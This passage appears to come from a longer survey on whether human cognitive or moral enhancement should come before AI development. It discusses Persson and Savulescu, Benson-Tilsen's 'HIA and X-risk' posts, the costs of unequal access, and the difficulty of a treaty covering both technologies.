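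Most of the other replies concern which kind of enhancement should come first. In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), Fenton points out that the science needed for moral enhancement might depend on cognitive enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise warn that holding back cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement. Harris thinks moral enhancement mostly is cognitive enhancement, because prejudices such as racism rest on false beliefs that education and clear thinking can correct. Carter and Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) that nobody can cleanly separate the two aims, since thinking well requires some moral qualities.

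Persson and Savulescu concede much of this. They say that faster science is worse in one respect but not necessarily worse overall, and that they never asked anyone to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They want both cognitive and moral enhancement, with some of the extra research directed at making people more moral. The philosopher David DeGrazia, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, shares their sense of urgency and their fear that small groups are gaining the ability to do terrible harm.

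Benson-Tilsen starts from almost the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, so extra intelligence should do more for the good ones. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but surgery takes a great deal of knowledge. He adds that people who want to build AGI can fail many times and learn from it, whereas people who want to build it safely may get only one attempt and have to do more of their thinking in advance.

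Enhancing people first could reduce the danger from AI or increase it, depending on how close the dangerous technology is. More knowledge about cutting mostly helps surgeons because knives already exist, but superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and more knowledge about minds could be what lets someone build it. Persson and Savulescu's worry is therefore strongest while developers still don't know how to build a superintelligence. If they already knew how, and a ban really kept them from doing so, further thinking would mostly help the people trying to make it safe.

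### Unequal access and rival states

Benson-Tilsen's case in *HIA and X-risk part 1* relies partly on enhancement being available to everyone. He argues that majorities keep dangerous minorities in check, so a technology that strengthens everyone also strengthens the majority. If only a few people had it, they could use it to evade the rules.

Early access would be far from universal. At his rough guess of $100,000 per genome, enhancing the approximately 130 million children born each year would cost $13 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's annual output. The United States could cover its 3.6 million births for about $360 billion, or roughly 5% of federal spending. A few rich countries could therefore offer enhancement to every family decades before most of the world could, and each might consider its own programme fair.

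The first enhanced generation could also have too much influence. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that the public might trust them more than they deserved, and that they might persuade everyone to let them build AGI. A politician who had worked with them for years and found them nearly always right would have little reason to refuse. People left out of enhancement might conclude that they no longer had a say in the future, and stop pressing for any rules.

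A contest between states over enhancement could turn into one over AI. A government that learned of 10,000 enhanced infants in a rival country would have about twenty years before they were old enough to matter. It could start its own programme, but its children would always be younger. Building AI would be a quicker way to catch up. Benson-Tilsen makes the same point about regimes whose rivals develop enhancement without sharing it, and adds that a country willing to defy international pressure over enhancement would probably defy it over AI too.

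The two technologies would also be hard to cover in one treaty. Inspectors can look for data centres, but an embryo laboratory looks much like any other fertility clinic, and its results don't show for years. Sharing the methods openly would remove some of the motive for a race, but it would have to happen before any government had a generation of enhanced citizens whose advantage it wanted to protect.
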